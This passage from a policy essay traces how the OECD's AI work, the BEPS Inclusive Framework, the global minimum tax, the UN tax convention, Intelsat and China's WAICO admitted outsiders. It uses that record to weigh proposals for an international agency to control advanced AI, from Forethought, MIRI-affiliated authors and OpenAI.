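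The OECD's AI principles have had some influence on binding law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, defines an AI system much as the OECD does. But most EU countries belong to the OECD, so this is weak evidence that the principles changed what non-members do.

The Global Partnership on AI gives some non-members a say in the OECD's work on AI. It began in 2020 with 15 founding members, including India and Singapore, and merged with that work in July 2024. Its members are now 46 countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The countries are the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

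The partnership's members take part "on equal footing". Their plenary meets twice a year, approves the work programme, endorses policy papers and decides on new members. An applicant must adhere to the AI Principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI, be able to nominate experts and pay €20,000 a year. Every existing member must also approve the applicant, so the partnership is itself a club. Members outside the OECD can help decide what the partnership works on, but only the OECD Council can change the principles that applicants must adhere to.

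### How the tax rules opened to other countries

Multinational companies can cut their tax by moving profits on paper. Suppose a company earns $100 million in Kenya and pays $90 million of it in brand fees to a sister company in a country with no profit tax. Kenya can then tax only $10 million. From 2013 to 2015, the OECD and G20 countries wrote a 15-part plan against this practice, which they called base erosion and profit shifting. China, India, Brazil and other G20 members outside the OECD took part, but most developing countries did not.

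In 2016 the OECD and the G20 opened the work to other countries through a new body, the Inclusive Framework. A country that joined had to accept four minimum standards from the finished plan. They cover harmful tax breaks, abuse of tax treaties, reports by large companies on what they earn and what tax they pay in each country, and the settlement of disputes between tax authorities. Everyone accepts the same standards, so newcomers don't negotiate individual terms as countries joining the WTO do.

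The framework had 82 members at its first meeting, in Kyoto in June 2016, according to the OECD. Guatemala became the 148th in late 2025, as the OECD announced in *Guatemala joins the Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2025). Some members, such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, are territories, but the framework includes well over half of the world's states.

Many governments joined because they wanted help taxing multinationals or a say in the next set of rules. Others had less choice. In 2017 the European Union began to list jurisdictions it considered uncooperative on tax, and one of its tests was whether they had committed to the minimum standards. A small financial centre that stayed out of the framework risked being listed.

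### The 2021 agreement

The framework's members then negotiated a two-part deal. The first part would let countries tax a share of the largest multinationals' profits if the companies have customers there, even if they have no office there. The second would set a minimum tax of 15 per cent for groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million.

In July 2021, 130 members backed the outline. International Tax Review's *130 countries sign up to BEPS 2.0 framework, but holdouts persist* named Ireland, Hungary and Nigeria among those that did not. By October, 136 of the 140 members had agreed, including Ireland and Hungary. Only Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had not.

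The July text had set the minimum rate at "at least 15%", and negotiators removed the words "at least", which had worried the Irish government, in return for Ireland's signature. Kenya and Nigeria objected to giving up their own taxes on digital companies and to thresholds that would exclude most of the multinationals they hoped to tax, but they did not get changes that satisfied them. This comparison is only suggestive, since Ireland asked for a smaller change and hosts many of the companies concerned.

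Rich countries have held out too. As of December 2025, Canada, a founder of the OECD, was still not on the list of members that had approved a follow-up statement in 2023 (OECD, 2025).

### Why a country loses revenue by staying outside the minimum tax

No member has to introduce the minimum tax, but members agreed to accept its use by others. Suppose a large group has a subsidiary that makes $100 million in profit in a country with a 9 per cent tax. The rules exempt some profit for real local activity, measured by payroll and physical assets, and in this case the exemption is $10 million. The top-up is the gap between 9 and 15 per cent, applied to the rest:

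(15% − 9%) × ($100 million − $10 million) = $5.4 million

The country where the subsidiary operates can collect this money first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the country of the group's parent company may collect it under the income inclusion rule. If the parent's country has no such rule, other countries where the group operates may divide the money under the undertaxed profits rule.

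| Choice of the subsidiary's host country | Host collects | Other countries can collect | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 9% tax and add a domestic top-up | $14.4 million | 0 | $14.4 million |
| Keep the 9% tax only | $9 million | $5.4 million | $14.4 million |
| Cut the tax to zero, with no top-up | 0 | $13.5 million | $13.5 million |

The group pays the same amount in the first two rows, so a host that declines to collect the top-up gives up $5.4 million and gains no advantage in attracting investment. Even a tax rate of zero would save the group only another $0.9 million, the 9 per cent tax on the exempt profit.

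This pressure works on any host country, including one that never joined the Inclusive Framework. GATT members could deny an outsider their tariff cuts, whereas governments that adopt the minimum tax can collect tax that an outsider chose not to charge. The pressure depends on how many countries adopt the rules. If neither the parent's country nor any other country where the group operates has done so, nobody collects the $5.4 million and the low rate still attracts investment. The European Union's adoption of the minimum tax from 2024 therefore mattered to countries far outside Europe.

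Ireland resisted the 15 per cent corporate tax rate but has benefited from it. On 2 December 2026 its deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, said the rate would bring in €5 billion the following year and about €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Few countries will gain as much, because foreign companies book unusually large profits in Ireland.

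### The exemption for American groups

The United States helped design the minimum tax, but Congress never adopted it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the 2021 deal had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American companies. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt groups with American parents from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax.

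The Inclusive Framework turned this deal into detailed rules in January 2026. The official reason for exempting US multinationals is that American law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits firmly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026). EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals from most Pillar Two global* (2026) reports that the exemption applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026.

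Critics reply that the American minimum tax on foreign profits works differently from the OECD's. It lets a company average its foreign taxes, so high tax in Germany can make up for low tax in Bermuda, whereas the OECD's rules test each country separately. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, wrote in *UN tax convention advances toward zero draft* (2026) that OECD countries had given up billions in revenue under pressure.

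Host countries can still charge American groups their own domestic top-up taxes (DLA Piper, 2026), but the exemption gives them less reason to. If the subsidiary in the example belongs to an American group and its host charges only the 9 per cent tax, other countries can no longer collect the $5.4 million under the OECD's rules. The group saves that money, minus any extra tax it owes in the United States, so the host can again use a low rate to attract American investment.

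How governments made this decision also shows the limits of equal footing. Seven governments settled the main point in June 2025. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) describes the package that followed as an agreement by the framework "including 147 countries and jurisdictions". The other members could have objected, but by then a refusal would have reopened a dispute between the United States and its largest allies. Consensus gave small members a formal veto that few could use in practice, much as it did when the Uruguay Round closed.

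Members are now working out how to check one another's minimum tax laws, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Previews Peer Review Process for Global Minimum Tax Laws* (2026). A government whose law fails review could lose its first claim to the top-up tax. That would make these reviews more powerful than those on bribery, where a bad report does little more than damage a country's reputation.

### What developing countries say about equal footing

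Developing countries object partly to the order of events. *The Long Road to the UN Tax Convention* (2025), a campaign document from the Global Alliance for Tax Justice, complains that countries had to endorse standards "which they had had no role in shaping" before they could help negotiate new ones. This accurately describes the entry terms for every country outside the OECD and the G20.

They also complain about decisions made after they joined. Fabricius (2026), in *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax*, quotes Logan Wort, a former head of the African Tax Administration Forum, who called the framework a body "where we had a seat and no vote". The framework works by consensus, so formally France has no more of a vote than Ghana. But a steering group of 28 countries leads the work, with support from the OECD's own staff. A country with two or three specialists in international tax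 can't follow every working party, let alone draft alternatives.

The results have also disappointed many of these countries. The part of the 2021 deal that would have given them new rights to tax large digital companies has stalled. IISD's *UN Convention on Tax* cites estimates by the South Centre and a West African tax body that these countries would gain more from their own taxes on digital services. Both bodies work for developing countries, and their figures leave out the cost of American retaliation, which has deterred several governments from introducing such taxes. In October 2026, members of the framework asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work on the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

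### The rival convention at the United Nations

In December 2022 Nigeria put a resolution to the UN General Assembly on behalf of the African states, and the Assembly agreed to start talks on tax cooperation. A year later 125 countries voted to prepare a UN tax convention, with 48 against and 9 abstaining, according to Austaxpolicy's *125 countries vote for creating a UN tax convention*. In December 2024 the Assembly approved terms for the negotiations by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions, including the EU's members. The nine opponents were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (EY, 2025). All of them belong to the OECD except Argentina, which is a candidate.

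The American delegation walked out on the first day of the organisational session in February 2025. The other delegations spent most of the four days debating how the committee should make decisions. France and several others proposed that it decide only by consensus, but they lost by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025*, 2025). The committee must try for consensus, but if that fails it can adopt the convention by a simple majority and the more detailed protocols by a two-thirds majority.

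The negotiators are writing a general convention and two protocols, one on taxing services sold across borders and one on tax disputes. Their first full draft would open the convention to every state and let each choose which protocols to join. Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026), a detailed record by a group that supports the convention, shows how much governments disagreed when they discussed that draft in August.

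The states negotiating the UN tax convention disagreed most about the existing rules. One article would require parties to bring their current tax treaties into line with the convention, and to renegotiate a treaty in good faith if the other party asked. Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and many others thought this would create legal uncertainty and limit their sovereignty. Brazil, India and the African states argued that the convention would change little without this duty. Kenya objected to using OECD frameworks as the starting point because many UN members had not helped write them, according to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026).

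Governments also disagreed about how to tax services. African states want to tax the whole payment as it leaves the country. Suppose a Kenyan firm pays a foreign consultancy $1 million and Kenya withholds 10 per cent. Kenya collects $100,000 without examining the consultancy's accounts. But if the consultancy's costs were $800,000, the tax takes half its profit. A 30 per cent tax on the profit alone would raise $60,000, but Kenya would have to check the costs of a company with no office there. Many OECD countries consider taxing the whole payment excessive, while African governments see it as the only method they can enforce.

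A few European delegates sat out part of one August session in protest at the services draft. Belgium said that if the majority would decide anyway, countries that disagreed had no reason to contribute. Supporters of the convention were unhappy too. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions found both protocols too dependent on existing treaties and methods for dividing profits. Even in a forum where developing countries can outvote rich ones, negotiators have built partly on the rules that rich countries wrote.

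The lead negotiators of the UN tax convention published a revised draft on 16 November 2026 (Center for Economic and Social Rights, *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*). The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November and runs until 10 December. Three more sessions follow in 2027, before the texts are due at the General Assembly that September (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*).

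Countries repeated the August argument in the first week of talks in Nairobi. Norway, the United Kingdom and Germany said an existing convention already covers help between tax authorities. Kenya replied that existing standards should meet those of the new convention, not the reverse. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page the group updates during the talks, reports these exchanges.

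A majority could adopt this convention over the objections of most OECD members, but it would not bind states that refused to join. UNCTAD's majority had the same problem with tariffs in 1964. Developing countries have a stronger position on tax than they had on tariffs, since a government does not need permission from the recipient's government to tax payments that leave its territory. But its existing treaties may forbid such a tax, and the recipient's home country may tax the same income again. That is why Wort thinks a convention would achieve little without majority voting, automatic changes to conflicting treaties and a strong protocol on services.

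### Whether taking part replaced joining

The bribery convention has mostly served as a step towards OECD membership. Six of its eight non-OECD parties are now candidates to join the OECD. The other two candidates, Indonesia and Thailand, asked in 2025 to join the convention, and the OECD describes this as an integral part of Indonesia's accession. Of the five non-members that signed at the start, Slovakia and Chile have since joined the OECD, but Argentina, Brazil and Bulgaria still have not joined almost 29 years after signing.

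The tax framework differs because about a hundred of its members are not candidates for the OECD. It probably kept few of them out of the OECD. OECD members never planned to admit nearly that many countries, and many of the framework's members would have struggled to meet the OECD's criteria or did not want to adopt its rules on investment, the environment and other subjects. Without the framework, most of these countries would have had no part in the tax talks.

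There is little sign that it delayed enlargement either. The OECD has kept admitting countries since the Kyoto meeting and is in talks with eight more. If any country's entry was delayed, the most likely cases are China, India and South Africa, large non-members that the OECD has been interested in since at least 2004. They now cooperate with the OECD on tax and have a say on the subject, but they have no veto in its Council and do not have to open their other policies to review. Both sides may prefer this to membership, although China and India might have stayed out in any case.

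The framework worked less well as a substitute for a say in decisions. Most of the world's governments joined within a few years, but the OECD and the G20 had already written the minimum standards, and the G7 could still settle the American exemption among themselves. Six and a half years after the Kyoto meeting, the African states took their case to the UN, though many of them already belonged to the framework.

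## What the record predicts for an AI agency that starts as a club

Under several proposals, a few governments would set up an agency to control the most advanced AI and admit other states later. The proposals differ most on whether the United States and China should both be founders. China has already set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which the United States has not joined.

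### Who would found the agency and who would decide

The most detailed plan for a club of allies is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought presents as work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Under the plan, nine countries would found the project: five that already share intelligence with one another (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire companies to build AGI for them and would ban the largest training runs outside the project.

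Other governments could join later by buying shares and accepting the rules. Forethought wants China to join this way and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. Companies could buy shares too, but only countries could vote. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that keep to the limits on training, and later entrants could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

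Each member's votes depend on its share, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Turning away a willing applicant would also take a two-thirds vote, whereas a single member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can keep a state out.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty to stop the most advanced AI from being built until it is safe. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would start as the only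 members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty. The council could later add states with significant power over AI development, and as many countries as possible would join the treaty itself.

OpenAI supports a US-led AI body that would include China. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, describes a forum for setting safety benchmarks, sharing information about risks and coordinating policy on high-risk uses of AI. The article mentions no procedure for joining or voting.

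Middle powers could also start a club without either superpower. In Forethought's plan, a few democracies form a coalition without the United States, then bargain with it as a bloc. They could threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI products, or start a rival project, which Forethought compares to Airbus.

| Proposal | Founders | Who may join later | Who decides |
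|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's AGI project | The United States and eight allies | Governments and companies that buy shares and accept the rules | The United States on most questions; two-thirds of votes and of founders on major ones |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | The United States and China lead | As many states as possible | An Executive Council of two, which can expand |
| OpenAI's governance body | The United States leads and China belongs | Not reported | Not reported |
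| Forethought's middle-power coalition | A few democracies other than the United States | The United States, by negotiated agreement | Not specified |

### How Intelsat outgrew American control

Forethought modelled its project on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in August 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States had most of the technology. Its partners were mainly Western European countries, along with Canada, Japan and Australia. European governments began negotiating as a group in 1963, much as Forethought now suggests middle powers should.

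Under the interim agreement of 1964, an American company called Comsat managed the network and held 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat's own share, so Comsat needed some support from its partners but could block any important decision. Forethought's voting rules would have a similar effect, since the United States would need about another 15 per cent of the votes to pass a major decision and could block any it disliked.

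Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join Intelsat. Strictly speaking, it was not a club, because its members could not choose which states to admit. But the founders limited later entrants to a combined maximum of 17 per cent of the shares, taken proportionally from existing members' holdings. Comsat's 61 per cent share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 per cent (83 per cent of 61).

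The founders had agreed in 1964 to replace these terms with permanent ones, and talks opened in Washington in 1969. By then dozens more countries had joined, and many members wanted less American control. The permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the network and capped any member at 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board. Each government also got one vote in a separate assembly, and an international staff took over management from Comsat. Intelsat had more than 80 members by 1973 and more than 140 when it became a private company in 2001.

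The members had agreed that the 1964 terms would be temporary, which probably did a lot to loosen American control. If those terms had been permanent, Comsat could have used its voting power to protect its position. Forethought copies this feature in its draft treaty, which would require members to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

But the United States had reasons to share control of satellites that may not apply to AGI. Each country that joined Intelsat gave the existing members another place to call, so the network became more valuable to everyone as it grew. An AI model does not become much more useful to its owners when another country gets access to it. Once AGI exists, the state with the most control over it may need its partners far less, so five years after that point is a poor time to renegotiate.

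The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat but stayed out. In 1971 it founded a rival satellite organisation, Intersputnik, with eight allies. Intersputnik's treaty also describes it as "an open international organization". The Soviet Union joined Intelsat only as the Cold War was ending, so a legal right to join was not enough to bring in the founders' main rival.

### The organisation China founded in Shanghai

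China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. The first signatories included Russia, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Eight more states (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

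By 9 November China counted 38 founding members and said it was the first to ratify the agreement, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). China's legislature had approved ratification three days earlier, in a decision that Beijing Daily published. The other 37 had therefore signed but not ratified at that point, nearly four months after the ceremony.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's first 37 members. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, reports that any state can join and that a Council will make the decisions. If members cannot refuse an applicant, WAICO is not a club, although it has started with only about a fifth of the world's states.

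None of the 37 belongs to the OECD or NATO, but three of them, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, belong to the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, and Brazil and Indonesia are candidates to join the OECD itself. Governments outside the Western alliances can evidently take part in both camps for now.

WAICO will train officials and engineers, match suppliers of AI with countries that want to use it, and support the UN's work. Its functions also include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states. The agreement mentions reducing risks, but none of WAICO's three priorities would limit what a developer may build. In that respect, WAICO is closer to the OECD's AI work than to the treaty Scher and colleagues propose.

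### Four predictions

**Admission will follow alliances if members choose whom to admit.** In 1955 the United States pressed GATT's other members to admit its ally Japan. An American-led AI club would probably admit an ally such as France, which is not among the nine founders Forethought proposes, before an equally capable non-ally. Forethought's rule that only a two-thirds vote can exclude an applicant would make favouritism harder, but members could still delay the sale of shares.

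If such a club admitted India or Brazil while allies with similar AI industries and safety rules were still waiting, that would count against the prediction. The prediction applies less clearly to a body led by China. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank admitted many members that had no security ties with Beijing, and WAICO may do the same.

**If the agency decides by consensus, the founders' standards will be hard to change, and each new member will gain a veto.** In March 2026, India alone blocked a WTO investment agreement that 131 members wanted. An AI agency with the same rule would struggle to tighten a training limit once a member had built its industry around the old one. Loosening the limit would be just as hard, which helps founders who start with a strict one.

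Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by admitting many states to the treaty but very few to its council, so only a small group has to agree on a change. Forethought's weighted votes also avoid it, although they leave the United States with a veto on major decisions. The prediction would therefore fail only if an agency that decides by consensus made its main limits much stricter soon after admitting many new members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group nearly did this in 1992, but only after France had dropped its objection to full inspections, so the attitude of the most powerful members may matter more than the number of vetoes.

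**Later entrants will face stricter terms when the founders are in no hurry to admit them.** China's 2001 entry protocol banned most export taxes, which the WTO's original members could still charge. In an AI agency, founders might open only certain data centres to inspectors and then require newcomers to open all of theirs. A country that wants advanced chips and can get them only from the founders would probably accept.

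China would be in a stronger position applying to an AI club today than it was in the WTO talks, because it already develops advanced AI and could continue doing so outside the club. A closer comparison is the Basel Committee, which invited China quickly in 2009 because its members needed China's cooperation. China's entry into an American-led agency on the same terms as the founders would therefore be only weak evidence against the prediction, and much stronger evidence would be a small state with no AI industry and no powerful friends getting those terms.

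**Outsiders will organise elsewhere unless they gain something by joining.** Developing countries did this with UNCTAD in 1964, and African states did it with the UN tax talks in 2022. WAICO partly fits this pattern. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* notes that WAICO emerged as the United States tightened export controls on advanced chips and on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. China portrays those controls as an attempt to preserve US technological dominance.

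But there was no American-led AI agency to exclude these states, so WAICO is better evidence that China can organise countries that want technology than that exclusion drove them to act. The prediction would fail if a club of allies controlled advanced AI for several years and the states outside neither tried to negotiate with it nor strengthened a rival. It would also look weaker if most WAICO signatories never ratified, since signing alone commits a government to very little.

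### How AI differs from trade and nuclear exports

AI changes much faster than states join organisations. Joining the WTO has taken more than nine years on average, and joining the OECD has recently taken three to seven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

Suppose a country applies to join an agency that bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. If the trend continues and negotiations take three years, a developer could then stay within the limit and build a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing when the country applied. If negotiations take seven years, the factor would be about 2,200.

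Scher and colleagues would let the parties adjust the thresholds while the agreement is in force, and expect that the exact numbers might not go into the treaty itself. They would also restrict research on better training methods, to slow the trend. Either approach makes control over later changes more important and the founding text less important. It also suggests that an AI agency should quickly invite at least the states that already build advanced AI, as the Basel Committee did with its new members, rather than put them through long reviews like the OECD's.

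The benefits of an AI agency would also be unusually mixed, because only some of them can be limited to members. If members stop building a dangerous system, everyone is safer, including people in states that refused to join. A government could therefore free ride by staying out and letting its own companies keep building such systems. But members can withhold access to chips and models, much as GATT members could withhold tariff cuts.

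Both detailed proposals use access to make joining worthwhile. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, only its parties could own or run large quantities of AI chips. Forethought's proposal would let non-members share the profits, trade in AI products and use some models if they stopped training advanced ones of their own. Members would cut off non-members that refused.

This pressure depends on the club remaining the main supplier. If WAICO's members can get good open-source models and Chinese chips, a threat to withhold American models and chips will put much less pressure on them. A state with access to both sides' technology can also bargain with each for better terms. GATT had no such competitor, because nobody outside it could offer exporters a market as large as the American and European ones.

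The number of members is a poor guide to how well an agency can prevent dangerous development. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but adds that most have limited technological capabilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, another developer would catch up in perhaps two years. On these rough figures, adding China would gain far more time than adding a hundred states with no AI industry. The other states would still matter later, because one of them could become the next developer or a place to hide computing.

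### The case for a universal body

Supporters of a universal agency can point out that clubs rarely open as far as their founders promise. Of the four in this history, only GATT became near-universal, and much of its growth came through a special route for former colonies. If an AI agency's founders say that others can join later, outsiders have good reason to ask for a right to join to be written into the treaty.

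They also have a strong argument about fairness. A mistake with advanced AI could harm people in every country, yet most governments would have no say in the rules. Economic Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, argued in November that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. Forethought concedes that the founding group in its own plan is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

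An agency with universal membership could set different duties for different states. A country without large data centres might only have to report its chip imports, while one that trains advanced models would accept inspectors. Similar arrangements let GATT and the IMF start with varied members. An agency like this would also give WAICO's signatories less reason to build a separate system.

Forethought replies that a UN-led project is less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could get stuck in the Security Council. Founders could avoid that deadlock by giving the agency its own voting rules, as the founders of the IMF and Intelsat did. The feasibility objection is harder to answer, because a universal AI agency would have no more power over a developer that stayed out than UNCTAD's majority had over rich countries' tariffs.

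A small council inside a nearly universal treaty, as Scher and colleagues propose, might overcome this, because the states with the most advanced AI would keep control of the treaty's most important decisions. It would do much less to address the complaint about fairness, because if only the United States and China decide, a hundred other members will have signed up to rules they can't change. Seats for regional blocs, like the African Union's in the G20, could give those members some influence without making the council too large to act quickly.

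### The case for including the main rivals from the start

Others accept a small club but think it must include both the United States and China. The best historical case for this view is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included the Soviet Union and France from the start. Leaving out a rival may be more dangerous in AI. A country that buys a reactor from a careless supplier still needs years of work to build a bomb, whereas Scher and colleagues fear that a single superintelligent system, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

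Forethought left China out of the founding group because it assumed the United States would refuse to include it. It also expects democracies to demand more checks on one another's power, which would make it less likely that one government could use AGI to rule the rest. A group of allies would probably also agree sooner. But Forethought lists racing or conflict with China among the drawbacks of its plan, and a later offer of shares may not persuade China to join after it has spent years trying to catch up. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for more than 25 years, even though entry was open.

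Including rivals has a disadvantage too. France's presence among the nuclear suppliers delayed the rule on full inspections for 17 years. An agency founded by the United States and China would probably start with modest rules that both governments could check for themselves, such as a requirement to report large data centres. Scher and colleagues expect something similar and suggest starting with confidence-building measures before moving to a full halt.

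The choice of founders should therefore depend on what the agency is for. Allies can share the cost of a research project, train officials or agree on product standards without China, and can admit others later at little risk. An agency meant to stop a dangerous kind of AI cannot work for long without China, because its members would hold back while their strongest competitor continued. For that purpose, a weak agreement that includes China is probably a better start than a strict one between allies, if it has a fixed date for renegotiation and does not give every later entrant a veto.
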